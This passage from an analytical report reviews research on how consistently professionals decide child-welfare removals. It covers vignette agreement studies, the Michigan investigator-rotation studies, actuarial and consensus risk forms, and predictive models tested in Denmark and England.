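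He summarised their agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which does for ratings on a scale roughly what kappa does for yes-or-no answers:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between professionals + remaining variance)

The variance between professionals arises because some are generally stricter than others. The remaining variance comes from everything else, such as one professional reacting strongly to a particular detail. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) would be 1 if ratings depended only on the case and 0 if they depended only on who did the rating.

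The ICC was 0.32 for risk and 0.24 for placement. Differences between the cases therefore did not explain about three-quarters of the variation in how strongly professionals leaned towards placement. This is poor agreement by the usual standards for clinical tests, although Gautschi warns against applying those standards mechanically. An ICC also depends on how varied the cases are. All 54 cases involved a neglected toddler and a single mother, and the ICC would probably have been higher if they had varied more in severity, from a missed dental appointment to broken bones.

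In the more severe versions, the professionals' risk ratings tended to spread out while their views on placement came closer together. They could agree that a child should probably leave home but disagree about how much danger the child was in. For Dana, their risk ratings tended to come closer together while their views on placement spread out.

### Whether experts agree more

Rossi, Schuerman and Budde (1999), in *Understanding Decisions about Child Maltreatment*, gave written summaries of real American cases to 27 child-welfare experts and 103 front-line workers. Decisions on identical cases varied widely within both groups, which suggests that lack of training does not fully explain the disagreement.

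The researchers also used regression to try to predict the decisions from the facts of each case. Experts and workers gave weight to the same kinds of facts, but the facts predicted their decisions poorly. The two groups therefore seem to have agreed in general on what matters but applied it differently to individual children.

Rossi and his co-authors concluded that the system errs in both directions, failing to remove some children who need to be removed and removing others unnecessarily. Their evidence only partly supports this, because the disagreement shows that errors occur but not how they divide between missed harm and needless removal.

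*Decisions on Placement and Family Preservation* (Schuerman, Rossi and Budde, 1999) provides more evidence on the second kind of error by examining family preservation services, which give families intensive help at home so that the child does not have to leave. Experts and workers disagreed even more over who should get this help than over placement, and most of the children they referred to it would have stayed at home without it. The services were therefore going mainly to families they were not designed for, and an agency that counted every child who stayed at home as a removal avoided would greatly overstate their success.

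Studies differ on whether experience affects professionals' decisions. In the Netherlands, de Haan, van der Asdonk and colleagues, in *The quality of out-of-home placement decisions*, put four cases to 25 children's judges, 34 child-welfare professionals and 85 master's students. Neither work experience nor professional background affected whether participants would remove a child, but doubting that parents can change made them more likely to do so. The judges were more likely to have this doubt than the child-welfare professionals were. In a study of 24 social workers, however, Kleipoedszus (2024) found clear differences between novices and experts in how they rated risk and what they chose to do about it. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, reports that maltreatment investigators place fewer children as they gain experience. These findings do not show that experienced workers are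 more accurate, since placing fewer children reduces unnecessary removals but may also leave more children in danger.

Experts may agree more when judging what has already happened to a child. *Divergent interpretations of child abuse in legal judgments* (Tang, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 criminal judgments from Taiwan, most of them about children who had died or been left severely disabled. Seventeen recorded the opinion of a forensic medical examiner, and in two of these the examiner rejected the treating doctors' conclusion that the child had been abused. In one, the examiner blamed a baby's fractures on an accident during physical rehabilitation, and the court acquitted. In the other, a baby had died after two weeks in intensive care, and the court convicted her mother despite the examiner's view. But prosecutors had thought these cases strong enough to bring to trial, so the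 sample probably overstates how often such experts agree about injuries in general.

### Adding people and adding information

Professionals seldom decide a removal entirely alone, and one might expect a group to be more consistent. The Swiss figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If several professionals rate a case independently and someone averages their ratings, the reliability of the average is

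k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

where k is the number of professionals. With an ICC of 0.24 for placement, the average of three has a reliability of 0.49, which is about double but still modest. It would take 13 professionals to reach 0.80. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but not a belief that all the professionals share, so even the 13 could be reliably wrong.

Discussion differs from averaging individual judgments because a colleague may point out a fact that the others missed or, as the Scottish panel member found, simply sway them. The Dutch participants each decided alone, which de Haan and colleagues count as a limitation because Dutch professionals normally consult one another. Gautschi also measured individual answers, using an online survey in Switzerland. For ambiguous cases, he recommends getting several professionals' views and showing the decision-maker where they differ.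 If a team reports only its final recommendation, a judge or panel may mistake a narrow majority for general agreement.

De Haan and her co-authors also tested whether better information increases agreement. In two of the four cases, they added a paragraph describing how the parents had responded to a short course of video feedback, in which parents watch recordings of themselves with their child and learn to read the child's signals. The added paragraph increased agreement on the most controversial cases and when the parents had improved. When the parents had not improved, the students agreed more, but the judges and child-welfare professionals remained as divided as before.

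The researchers treat agreement as a sign of good decisions, but a vivid, irrelevant detail could produce just as much agreement. People judging a vignette also have no contact with the family. They cannot watch Dana with her mother, ask a follow-up question or return the next week, any of which might resolve a disagreement or start a new one.

### Michigan's rotation

In Michigan, an allegation that passes the first screening goes to a local office, which assigns it to the next investigator on a rotating list. Over time, each investigator in an office therefore gets a similar mix of families. If one places many more children in foster care than another, the difference probably comes from the investigators rather than the families.

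*Mechanism Reform* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024) used this to study 322,758 investigations between 2008 and 2016, involving 261,021 children and 908 investigators. Only 3.2% of the investigations ended in foster care. The study defines a false negative as a child whom the investigator leaves at home and whose home the agency later investigates again for maltreatment. A false positive is a child whom the investigator places in foster care but who would not have had a new investigation if left at home.

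False negatives are in the records. False positives are not, because of the selective-labels problem, but rotation offers a way around part of it.

Suppose that three investigators in one office each handle 1,000 children. Let N be the number of each investigator's children whom the agency would investigate again if all 1,000 stayed at home. Nobody knows N, but because of the rotation it is about the same for all three. Investigator A places 30 children, and the agency later investigates 160 of those she left at home. The other N − 160 children counted in N must be among the 30 she placed. Her remaining placements, 30 − (N − 160) = 190 − N, were unnecessary. The same calculation works for her colleagues.

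| Investigator | Children placed | Left at home and investigated again (false negatives) | Placed unnecessarily (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 160 | 190 − N |
| B | 50 | 150 | 200 − N |
| C | 50 | 160 | 210 − N |

When one investigator's false positives are subtracted from another's, N disappears. B has ten more false positives than A and ten fewer false negatives. She places more children, and half of the extra placements go to children who needed them. Whether that makes her better than A depends on how one weighs a needless removal against a missed case. C has 20 more false positives than A and misses just as many children, so on this measure C is simply worse. In general,

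difference in false positives = difference in placements + difference in false negatives

and both terms on the right are in the agency's records.

The comparison also shows that N is at least 160, because A's records alone contain that many new investigations, and at most 190, because A placed only 30 children. So at least ten of B's placements and at least 20 of C's must have been unnecessary, though nobody can say which. Comparing investigators can therefore establish that some removals were unnecessary without following the removed children.

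All this depends on the three investigators having similar caseloads. The 908 Michigan investigators averaged about 355 investigations each, which at the overall placement rate comes to only 11 placements, so an investigator could easily look skilled by luck. To guard against this, Baron and colleagues split the cases at random into two halves. They used one half to work out which investigators did better on which cases, and the other to test whether sending those cases to those investigators would have helped. They also compared investigators only within the same office, since families differ from one office to the next.

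### Matching cases to investigators

Baron and his co-authors used a machine-learning model to divide the cases into high and low risk of future maltreatment at home. Investigators in the same office varied considerably in their comparative advantage on high-risk cases, meaning how much better they did on these than on low-risk ones, relative to their colleagues. An office could therefore reduce its errors without hiring or retraining anyone, by assigning more high-risk cases to the investigators who handle them best.

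If an office simply sent high-risk cases to the investigators who handle them best, 22% of investigators would be substantially worse off, and those with an advantage in high-risk work would lose the most. High-risk cases are exhausting, and when chance gave an investigator a caseload one standard deviation riskier than usual, her risk of leaving the job rose by nearly 150%.

The researchers propose letting investigators exchange cases. Each investigator can keep the usual mix, or she can take on extra high-risk cases and give up a larger number of low-risk ones, or do the reverse, at rates that depend on her record. Investigators would state their preferences and a computer would allocate the cases. Nobody ends up worse off, because anyone can keep the old arrangement.

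In a simulation on the Michigan data, this reduced false positives by 11%, false negatives by 1% and placements overall by 2%. Part of the gain must come from placing different children, because simply leaving more children at home would tend to increase false negatives. The total is still modest, since about 10,300 of the investigations ended in placement. Even if every placement had been unnecessary, an 11% reduction would have spared about 1,100 children from placement over the whole period.

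These percentages also allow a rough estimate of how common unnecessary removal was. Reassigning cases does not change how many children are at risk, so the fall in false positives must equal the fall in placements plus the fall in false negatives:

0.11 × false positives = 0.02 × placements + 0.01 × false negatives

Even without the last term, false positives make up 18% of placements, or about 13% on the most favourable assumption about how the published figures were rounded. The last term would raise the share to about 45% if the agency had to investigate again in one-tenth of the cases where the child stayed at home. But the 1% is rounded, and if it were really 0.5%, the share would be about 32%.

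A false positive in this sense can still be a reasonable decision. Suppose an investigator removes children only when the chance of serious harm at home is at least 40%. Among children right at that threshold, 60% would have been safe at home, and their removals count as false positives even if she estimated the risk perfectly. Conversely, a removal counts as correct if maltreatment would have continued at home, even if the child then did badly in foster care. *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes* (Bald, Chyn and colleagues, 2019) addresses the separate question of how removal affects children. It also relies on the chance assignment of investigators, but uses it to compare how children fare when similar families get a stricter or a more lenient one.

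Unlike the tools in Allegheny County and Colorado, the Michigan model would only help decide who investigates, not whether to remove a child. The investigator need not see a score, so she could neither defer to it nor dismiss it. The reassignment has only been simulated so far, and investigators might behave differently once their records affected their caseloads. The researchers argue that their scheme gives investigators little reason to perform badly on purpose, since better performance earns better terms.

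*Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, generalises the method to any organisation that assigns tasks by rotation. *Strategic Simplicity in Multidimensional Screening* (Valenzuela-Stookey, Baron and Lombardo), by three of the team's members, tests simpler allocation rules on child-welfare investigators and on prosecutors handling minor crimes. Both papers extend the original researchers' own work, so they do not independently confirm the Michigan gains.

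### Black and white children at equal risk

In another Michigan study, *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) used rotation to test whether race affects removal. They analysed more than 200,000 allegations and found that a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment at home.

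For this comparison, researchers need to know N for each group, not only the differences between investigators. They could measure N directly if an investigator left every child at home. No investigator does, but some place very few children, so researchers can extrapolate from their cases. If 14% of all children are investigated again under investigators who place 5%, 15% under those who place 3%, and 16% under those who place 1%, then about 16.5% would be investigated again if nobody placed any. Low placement rates help because researchers have to extrapolate only slightly beyond the data.

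An earlier version, *Racial Discrimination in Child Protection* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023), estimated that after an investigation, Black children were 1.7 percentage points, or 50%, more likely to enter foster care than white children at the same level of risk. This implies placement rates of about 5.1% for Black children and 3.4% for white children. The relative gap is large, but the absolute gap is 17 children in every 1,000 investigated.

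Call screeners also receive cases more or less at random, so the researchers could divide the gap between screening and investigation. Screeners accounted for up to 19% of it and investigators for the rest. Hotline tools such as Allegheny's show a score during screening, so even perfectly even-handed decisions at that stage would leave most of the gap in place.

A gap like this could mean that investigators remove too many Black children who would have been safe, or that they leave too many white children in dangerous homes. Baron and his co-authors found the gap concentrated among children who would have faced further maltreatment at home, which indicates that leaving white children in danger explains more of it than removing Black children needlessly. They suggest that "under-placement" may be hurting white children in high-risk situations. An agency that closed the gap only by removing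 fewer Black children might leave more of them in danger.

The People Lab reports that investigators' decisions reduce the over-representation of Black and Hispanic families, which appears to contradict the Michigan team's result. However, the People Lab looked at which families end up in the system, while the Michigan team compared children at equal risk. Investigators could correct some of the imbalance in who gets reported and still treat equally endangered children differently. The People Lab also found that investigators' decisions stayed stable under workplace stress, which is some evidence against the concern, raised in Scotland, that tired professionals decide differently.

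Both Michigan studies depend on what happens to children who stay at home. An investigator can influence this by helping their families, so skill at helping can look like skill at predicting which families are dangerous. Suppose B, in the invented office, is no better than C at recognising danger but is very good at arranging help. Ten of the families she leaves together recover, and the agency never hears of them again. She would have ten fewer false negatives than C, and the calculation would credit her with ten correct removals that she never made.

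The researchers also measured maltreatment by proxy, using the agency's own records, which miss any harm that nobody reports. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily for the same behaviour, some removals the researchers counted as necessary were needless, and the true gap between Black and white children at equal risk could be wider than 55%.

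## Early tests of scoring forms against professional judgement

The American experts and front-line workers in Rossi, Schuerman and Budde's study gave weight to the same kinds of facts but reached different decisions about the same children. Agencies introduced scoring forms partly to reduce such disagreement. A worker completes a short questionnaire about a family, and the answers produce a risk level. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) dates the first use of such tools in child welfare to the 1980s. Supporters still cite a comparison published in 2000, sixteen years before Allegheny County gave its hotline staff a computed score.

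### Two kinds of form

*Relative Validity of Actuarial- and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems* (Baird and Wagner, 2000) distinguishes two designs for risk assessment forms. For a consensus-based form, experts agree on which family characteristics matter. The worker assesses each one and then judges the overall risk. For an actuarial form, researchers study past cases, keep the questions whose answers were associated with later abuse or neglect, and assign points to the answers. The worker answers the questions, and the total gives the risk level.

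Suppose an agency looks back at families it has investigated. Within two years, it substantiated a new report against 18% of those with no earlier investigation, 28% of those with one or two, and 38% of those with three or more. Each step adds ten percentage points, so the form gives one point for one or two earlier investigations and two points for three or more. If family size had made no difference, the agency would have dropped that question, however important the experts thought it. The finished form might look like this:

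| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How many earlier investigations has the family had? | None 0, one or two 1, three or more 2 |
| Are there four or more children at home? | No 0, yes 1 |
| Is any child under two? | No 0, yes 1 |
| Does a parent misuse alcohol or drugs? | No 0, yes 1 |
| Was a parent maltreated as a child? | No 0, yes 1 |

A total of 0 or 1 means low risk, 2 or 3 moderate, and 4 to 6 high. A family with two earlier investigations, four children including a baby, no drug or alcohol problem, and a mother who was maltreated as a child scores 4, which is high.

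Any two workers who give these answers get the same risk level. On a consensus-based form, one might call the family high-risk because of the baby and the other moderate-risk because neither parent drinks. An actuarial form removes this disagreement about how to weigh the answers, but workers can still record different answers. If the mother tells only one worker about her childhood, the other worker's total is 3, and the form rates the family moderate-risk.

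The points on a form also reflect the families used to set them. North Carolina adopted Minnesota's form in 2002 instead of developing its own, according to the state Department of Health and Human Services' *NC Risk Assessment Validation*. North Carolina's workers complete the form at the end of an investigation, to help decide which families would benefit most from services. This decision comes after the hotline's, when the worker has already met the family.

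### Baird and Wagner's comparison

Baird and Wagner compared one actuarial form with two consensus-based ones. Baird's earlier report on the same three-year project, *Child Abuse and Neglect* (1997), identifies the three forms as Michigan's actuarial form, Washington State's risk matrix and the California Family Assessment Factor Analysis. Baird and Wagner mainly tested whether each form sorted cases into risk groups with significantly different rates of later reported maltreatment.

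In a hypothetical example of this test, two forms each rate the same 1,000 families, 200 of whom have a new report within two years.

| Risk level | Families | New reports, first form | New reports, second form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 32 (8%) | 72 (18%) |
| Moderate | 400 | 80 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| High | 200 | 88 (44%) | 48 (24%) |

The first form separates the families well, with an AUC of 0.71. The second hardly separates them at all, with an AUC of 0.54, so a worker learns little from its rating.

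Baird and Wagner concluded that actuarial systems were more accurate than consensus-based ones. This was partly a test of professional judgement, because workers using a consensus-based form weigh the factors themselves, though with the experts' list to guide them. Van der Put and Assink (2018), in *Misvattingen in de Nederlandse visie op risicotaxatie* ("Misconceptions in the Dutch view of risk assessment"), go further, citing this comparison and a test of a consensus-based form in Ontario as evidence that professionals' estimates are often no better than tossing a coin. Shlonsky, Black and Barber (2007) explain in *The Reliability and Predictive Validity of a Consensus-Based, Child Welfare Risk Assessment* that Ontario had made its 23-item form compulsory across the province.

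A form can pass Baird and Wagner's test and still make many errors. In the example, the first form rates 200 families high, and 112 of them have no new report. Of the 200 families who do have a new report, it rates 112 low or moderate. Van der Put and Assink object to calling the first 112 false positives, because these forms estimate a probability rather than make a diagnosis. A group with a 44% risk should include many families with no later report. That is a fair defence of the form, but an agency that acts on the rating must still decide what to do about each family, and more than half of those it treats as high-risk would have had no new report.

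Baird and Wagner also had an interest in the result. Rycus and Hughes (2003), in *Risk Assessment Policy Paper*, list both men as officers of the Children's Research Center, which helps agencies adopt actuarial forms. *Risk and safety assessment in child welfare* (D'Andrade, Austin and Benton, 2008), a review by researchers elsewhere, also found that actuarial forms predicted better than consensus-based ones. However, the review had few studies to go on, and those studies defined and measured outcomes differently. Hardly any covered decisions after the initial investigation, so the review provides little evidence about removal or compulsory measures.

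### When workers override the form

If a form weighs the facts better but a worker knows things that are not on it, letting the worker change the result might work better than relying on either alone. Johnson (2011), in *Validity and Utility of the California Family Risk Assessment Under Practice Conditions*, tested this in five California counties where workers were already using an actuarial form. He followed the families in 7,685 reports of abuse or neglect for two years to see whether the agency substantiated further maltreatment. Across 6,543 of the reports, the form predicted imperfectly but better than chance.

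Workers overrode the form in 114 cases (1.5%). In those cases, the form's original ratings predicted later maltreatment better than chance but the workers' ratings did not, so the overrides, if anything, made the predictions worse.

This is a small but direct test of combining a worker's judgement with a score. If a quarter of the 114 families had a new substantiated report, an AUC of 0.60 for the workers' ratings would have a margin of error from about 0.48 to 0.72, and Johnson could not have distinguished it from guessing. The workers may have had some skill that the sample was too small to show.

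The follow-up could also have been unfair to the workers. If a worker raised a family's rating and the agency's help then prevented maltreatment, her correct warning would look wrong in the records.

The low override rate also does not show that workers agreed with the form in the other 98.5% of cases. Some workers may have deferred to the form, or adjusted an answer until the total matched their own view, and neither would be counted as an override.

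The usual argument for allowing overrides comes from a 1954 example by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which Van der Put and Assink retell. A man goes to the cinema every Tuesday, so a formula gives a 90% chance that he will go this Tuesday. He breaks his leg that morning, and anyone who knows this will predict better than the formula. In child protection, the equivalent might be learning that a violent former partner has just moved back in.

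Van der Put and Assink accept the broken-leg example but doubt that it helps in practice. They argue that professionals see too many such exceptions and adjust so many ratings that the result is ordinary judgement again. Few facts about a family have an effect as obvious as a broken leg, and maltreatment usually results from several risks building up rather than from one. The studies they cite on adjusted ratings concern offenders, so those studies are only indirect evidence about families.

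They make one exception, arguing that raising an actuarial rating may improve accuracy while lowering it does harm, possibly because professionals give too much weight to a family's strengths. A rule that allowed only increases would resemble investigating every family on either the workers' list or the score's list, and it too would have to do better than investigating the families with the next-highest scores.

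Part of their evidence comes from *Screening for potential child maltreatment in parents of a newborn baby*, a Dutch study by van der Put, Bouwmeester-Landweer and colleagues. A short actuarial form that the parents filled in predicted maltreatment with an AUC of 0.700, compared with 0.591 for nurses' judgement and 0.720 for the two together. The differences were not statistically significant. Adding the nurse's opinion to the form's result also differs from what the California workers did, because an override discards the form's rating.

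### Pooled results and a test on the same families

*Predicting child maltreatment* (Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge, 2017) pooled 30 studies of 27 instruments, covering 87,329 people. The overall AUC was 0.681, a little below that of the better form in the invented example. Actuarial instruments outperformed clinical ones, which leave the final weighing to a professional. Instruments also predicted a first occurrence of maltreatment better than a repeat. This is a drawback for child-welfare agencies, because most of their forms are for families they have already investigated.

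A newer meta-analysis, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, pooled 28 studies published in English that its authors had found by the end of 2024. It reached almost the same overall AUC, 0.686, but a different ranking:

| Type of instrument | Who chooses the items | Who weighs them | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical judgement | Researchers, from evidence | The professional | 0.751 |
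| Actuarial | Researchers, from outcome data | A fixed rule | 0.662 |
| Consensus-based | Experts, by agreement | The professional | 0.580 |

Structured clinical judgement did significantly better than actuarial and consensus-based instruments. The difference between those two types was in the same direction as Baird and Wagner had found, but it was not statistically significant. Only four of the instruments were consensus-based.

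These averages come from different instruments used on different families, so they cannot show that professionals weigh facts better than a rule does. The actuarial group also ranges from five-question checklists to a New Zealand predictive risk model with 132 variables. Two of the structured-judgement studies concern SPARK, a Dutch interview for ordinary families with young children, few of whom had ever come to an agency's attention. The newer meta-analysis found no significant difference between general and high-risk populations, but it included so few instruments of each type that it could easily have missed a difference.

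*Early detection of risk for maltreatment within Dutch preventive child health care* (Van der Put, Stolwijk and Staal, 2023) is a study of SPARK that compares the two ways of weighing risk factors on the same children. It used interviews that health professionals held in 2007 and 2008 with the parents of 1,582 children aged about 18 months. The professionals noted whether each of 24 factors, such as social support or addiction, raised or lowered the risk, and then rated the family's overall risk as low, increased or high. The researchers checked national records for 2011 to 2018 to see which children became subject to a court protection order or went into foster or residential care.

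The professionals' overall rating had an AUC of 0.723 for these outcomes. Without using that rating, the researchers then added up the factors that correlated with the outcome, scoring each 0 if it was protective, 1 if neutral and 2 if a risk. The sum had an AUC of 0.802. The researchers weighted every factor equally because they think the number of risks matters more than which ones a family has.

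Both figures are based on the same professionals' observations of the same families, so the comparison tests only how those observations were weighed. It suggests that professionals noticed more than they used. However, two features of the design favour the sum. The professionals' rating had only three levels, which produces many ties, while the sum could take many values. The researchers also chose the factors using these children's outcomes, and a score usually does less well on families whose data were not used to choose its items. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so either feature could account for much of it.

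SPARK also shows that professionals can judge consistently. In an earlier study that Van der Put and her co-authors cite, trained professionals' overall ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.32 for risk ratings in Gautschi's Swiss vignettes. Part of this gap must come from the cases, because ordinary families vary much more than 54 versions of a vignette about one neglected toddler. The training and the fixed list of topics probably raised agreement too.

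### What workers enter

Even a perfect rule for adding up answers can produce a wrong score if the answers are wrong. Saxena and colleagues checked whether caseworkers' answers on Washington State's risk matrix matched the risks described in their notes for about 2,000 cases. An earlier research team had coded the notes for those risks. The matrix was one of the two consensus-based forms in Baird and Wagner's comparison. More than 30 states have adopted it, and developers have since reused its data in more complex algorithms.

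The matrix often did not match the notes. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the matrix recorded no risk on that point in 31.5% of cases. The figure was 27% for economic hardship and 25% for medical evidence of sexual abuse, but under 4% for medical evidence of neglect. In the other direction, where the notes indicated that a child could protect himself or herself, the matrix still recorded a moderate or higher risk on that point in 45% of cases.

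The researchers call these mismatches false negatives and false positives, but the comparison does not use later outcomes, and they warn that the percentages do not measure the matrix's accuracy. The same caseworker produced both records, and either could be wrong, or both could be right. For example, a worker might record that sexual abuse had occurred and then write that the child was no longer at risk because the mother had acted to protect her. Even so, discrepancies this common could change many families' ratings if one changed answer can move a family from high to moderate, as on the invented form.

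Some answers on the forms are also opinions, such as those about a parent's "cooperation with agency". In a model by Saxena and colleagues, this item was among those most strongly associated with a high overall risk rating. A parent may be uncooperative because she is hiding something, distrusts the agency or dislikes the worker. Since the caseworkers supplied both the items and the overall rating, the model shows which items are associated with their judgement of risk, not whether uncooperative parents harm their children more often.

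An actuarial form offers some protection because it gives no points to items that do not predict the outcome, but the protection is weaker when the outcome is substantiation. If investigators more readily substantiate reports against parents who argue with them, the form will give points for poor cooperation whether or not it is related to harm. Questions about facts, such as the number of earlier investigations, leave less room for opinion, and models built on administrative records take these facts directly from the files.

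### Later tests in other places

Actuarial forms have had mixed results since these early studies. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems* reports that the California form had an AUC of only 0.63 in its home state but was still chosen for Dutch use because it was short and easy to adapt. *Assessing the risk of child abuse in family interventions* found that the form predicted future maltreatment reports with an AUC of 0.69 among 491 Dutch families receiving intensive support.

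Results also depend heavily on which outcome is being predicted. Vial, van der Put and colleagues, in *Validation and further development of a risk assessment instrument for child welfare*, tested a widely used Dutch form on 3,681 assessments from five agencies, with at least a year of follow-up. Its AUC was 0.68 for child protection orders, 0.62 for residential care and 0.58 for new hotline reports. The figure for protection orders may be higher because agencies help bring them about, and a worker who has rated a family as high risk may be more likely to seek one. New reports more often come from people who have never seen the rating.

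The most serious recent criticism comes from Queensland, Australia. Jenkins and Tilbury (2024), in *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, found that the state's form failed both of their tests of racial equity. Most of its items predicted a family's race better than they predicted whether the child would return to the child protection system. The form also produced high rates of false positives for Indigenous children, rating many as high-risk who had no recorded recurrence.

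Practitioners in Queensland could use their discretion, which might have corrected the form's bias. Jenkins and Tilbury found that it did not.

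## Denmark and England: scores tested on past records

A predictive risk model uses existing records rather than a worker's answers to a form, so researchers can run it on thousands of old cases without showing any worker the result. A Danish team that did this reported that its model could help agencies find endangered children sooner, while an English team found no evidence that its models worked well. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team measured success.

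### A Danish model of removal

Danish municipalities received 120,870 referrals in 2018, more than one for every ten children in the country. Caseworkers must assess each child for immediate danger within 24 hours and then have four months to investigate whether the family needs an intervention. Interventions range from preventive services, such as a personal counsellor for the child or support for the parents, to removing the child from the home.

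For *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024) used 173,044 referrals from April 2016 to December 2017, concerning 90,644 children. They trained their models on about 70% of the referrals and tested them on the other 52,649. They kept all children of the same mother in the same group, so no model was tested on a sibling of a child in its training data. They used removal within four months as a proxy for maltreatment, and this followed 3.35% of the test referrals.

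The researchers tried two sets of data. The limited set held roughly what a caseworker can look up, such as who made the referral and why, earlier referrals and services, and who lives in the household. The full set added the child's health, school and criminal records and the parents' income, work and education. Both sets left out sex and ethnicity, because Danish law would not allow a tool in actual use to include them.

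The best model, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.87 with the full data and 0.86 with the limited data. A much simpler model that used only seven facts still reached 0.82. Six of the seven were about earlier referrals, services and removals, so most of the predictive power came from a family's history with the agency.

The model predicts what caseworkers decide, and facts they never saw cannot have shaped their decisions. A hospital record that caseworkers never saw could reveal a great deal about a child's danger at home and still add nothing to a prediction of removal. Rosholm and his co-authors are therefore wrong to infer from the small gain that caseworkers mostly have enough information.

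The extra data seemed to help more with children new to the agency, raising the AUC from 0.86 to 0.90. But only 0.65% of those referrals led to removal, or about 116 in the whole test, so the improvement is uncertain.

### Crime, health and school absence

Rosholm and colleagues tested whether the model predicted anything beyond caseworkers' decisions by comparing its scores with other records. They divided the referrals into ten equal groups, scored from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest), and looked up what happened to the children in 2018.

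Among children aged 15 or over, the odds of a criminal charge were 8.4 times as high at scores 9 and 10 as at scores 1 and 2. If 1% of the low-scoring children were charged, about 8% of the high-scoring children would be. The odds of being a victim of crime were 5.9 times as high. High-scoring children also had more physical and mental illness, worse teeth and more unauthorised absence from school. The pattern was similar among children for whom the agency had done nothing within four months, so the upheaval of being removed from home cannot explain it.

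These outcomes depend much less on caseworkers' opinions than removal does, so they are a useful check. But poverty can also contribute to bad teeth, missed school and criminal charges. The researchers treat the associations as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model predicts maltreatment.

The model in this check also used the full data, including children's earlier criminal, health and school records. A child with a past charge is more likely to face another, so part of the link with crime may have little to do with the family. Fractures, perhaps the closest of these outcomes to physical abuse, differed much less between groups. In 2017, 18.3% of referred children whom caseworkers removed had a fracture, compared with 15.2% of those they did not remove. For criminal charges, the figures were 15.3% and 6.1%.

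### Help that came late

Rosholm and his co-authors also tried to estimate how often caseworkers miss a child in danger. They counted a referral as a false negative if the agency did not intervene within four months but did in the following eight months. By this definition, 15.2% of the referrals on which the agency initially did not intervene were false negatives.

In their introduction, they write that more than 60% of these false negatives had a score of 9 or 10, but their detailed results give that share only for late removals. For late interventions of all kinds, most of which were preventive services, the share was about 31%. Scores of 9 and 10 cover a fifth of all referrals, so a random ranking would have put 20% there. The model was good at identifying late removals but only modestly better than chance at identifying late interventions in general.

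The table, calculated from the published shares for the full-data model, shows the false alarms beside the catches for every 1,000 referrals.

| What followed the referral | All referrals | Referrals scored 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention within four months | 177 | 67 |
| None within four months, but one in the next eight | 125 | 39 |
| No intervention within twelve months | 698 | 94 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

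Referrals scored 9 or 10, the top fifth, accounted for 76% of the removals that caseworkers made within four months. But caseworkers removed the child in only about 25 of these 200 referrals, so 87% were false positives when the outcome is removal within four months. Even at a score of 10, caseworkers removed the child in about 18% of cases.

If an agency had used the score to prompt a second look at referrals where it had not intervened, it would have reconsidered 133 of every 1,000 referrals. Of these, 39 were followed by a late intervention and 94 (71%) were not. Choosing 133 at random from the referrals without an intervention would have found about 20 late interventions, roughly half as many. The agency would still have missed 86 of the 125 late interventions. For late removals alone, the second look would have found about 17 out of 26, with 116 false alarms. An agency might accept that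 many false alarms if a second look meant rereading the file, but probably not if it meant another investigation.

It is also uncertain how many of the late interventions followed a mistaken decision. If a violent partner moved in six months after the referral, the caseworker may have been right at the time. The agency may also have made the right decision promptly but taken too long to carry it out. Removals delayed in this way should cluster just after the deadline, but Rosholm and his co-authors point out that late removals continued at a similar rate, following 2.0% of referrals between four and eight months and 1.7% between eight and twelve.

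This argument is fair for removals, but preventive services fell from 7.5% to 3.6% between the same two periods, as one would expect if some of them were slow to start. A steady rate of removal does not show whether removals reflect early mistakes or later crises, because crises in troubled families would also occur steadily.

The 15.2% is a share of referrals, not children. Two-thirds of the referrals concerned a child who had been reported before. If a school reported a child three times in the spring and the agency removed the child in the autumn, that child could count as three false negatives.

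The researchers also did not estimate how often the agency intervened needlessly, because a child who returns home after a removal may well have been in danger beforehand. The study does not fairly compare caseworkers with the model either. Caseworkers are right by definition on the outcome the model was trained to predict, because removal is their own decision, and they are wrong by definition on the late interventions.

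The team also examined whether the score could have flagged children earlier, using those with at least five referrals in a year. Children whom caseworkers eventually removed averaged about 8.5 on the first of their last five referrals. But children with as many referrals and no intervention averaged 8.1 on their last. A cut-off low enough to catch the removed children early would also flag many children for whom the agency never saw a need to act.

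### Four English authorities

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, spent 18 months testing models with four English local authorities and published its report in September 2020. Practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all. Most were about whether a case would become more serious. One model was built to predict whether a child whose case had been closed would come back within twelve months and go on to a child protection plan (a formal plan to keep an endangered child safe) or into care.

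CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) gives the number of models as 24, but Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* says the team tested each of the eight predictions in four versions, which would make 32. The versions showed whether text from social workers' reports improved the predictions, and how well a model did when it learned only from earlier cases, as it would have to in real use.

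Before starting, the team decided that a model would need an average precision above 0.65 to succeed, and none did. On average, the models missed four out of five children who later had the outcome, and when they flagged a child, they were wrong six times out of ten.

Seven of the eight outcomes occurred in 2% to 7% of cases. If an outcome occurs in 5% of cases, 50 children in 1,000 will have it. A model with the average error rates would flag 25 children, ten correctly and 15 wrongly, and miss 40 of the 50 who will have the outcome. CYP Now warns that a low score could discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

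Text from case notes improved some models and made others worse, although it describes a family in more detail than dates and categories can. Michael Sanders, the organisation's executive director and a co-author of the report, told Community Care that this surprised him, because text had helped considerably in his earlier study of a single borough. He suggested that case notes change as staff leave and working methods develop, so patterns learned from old notes stop applying.

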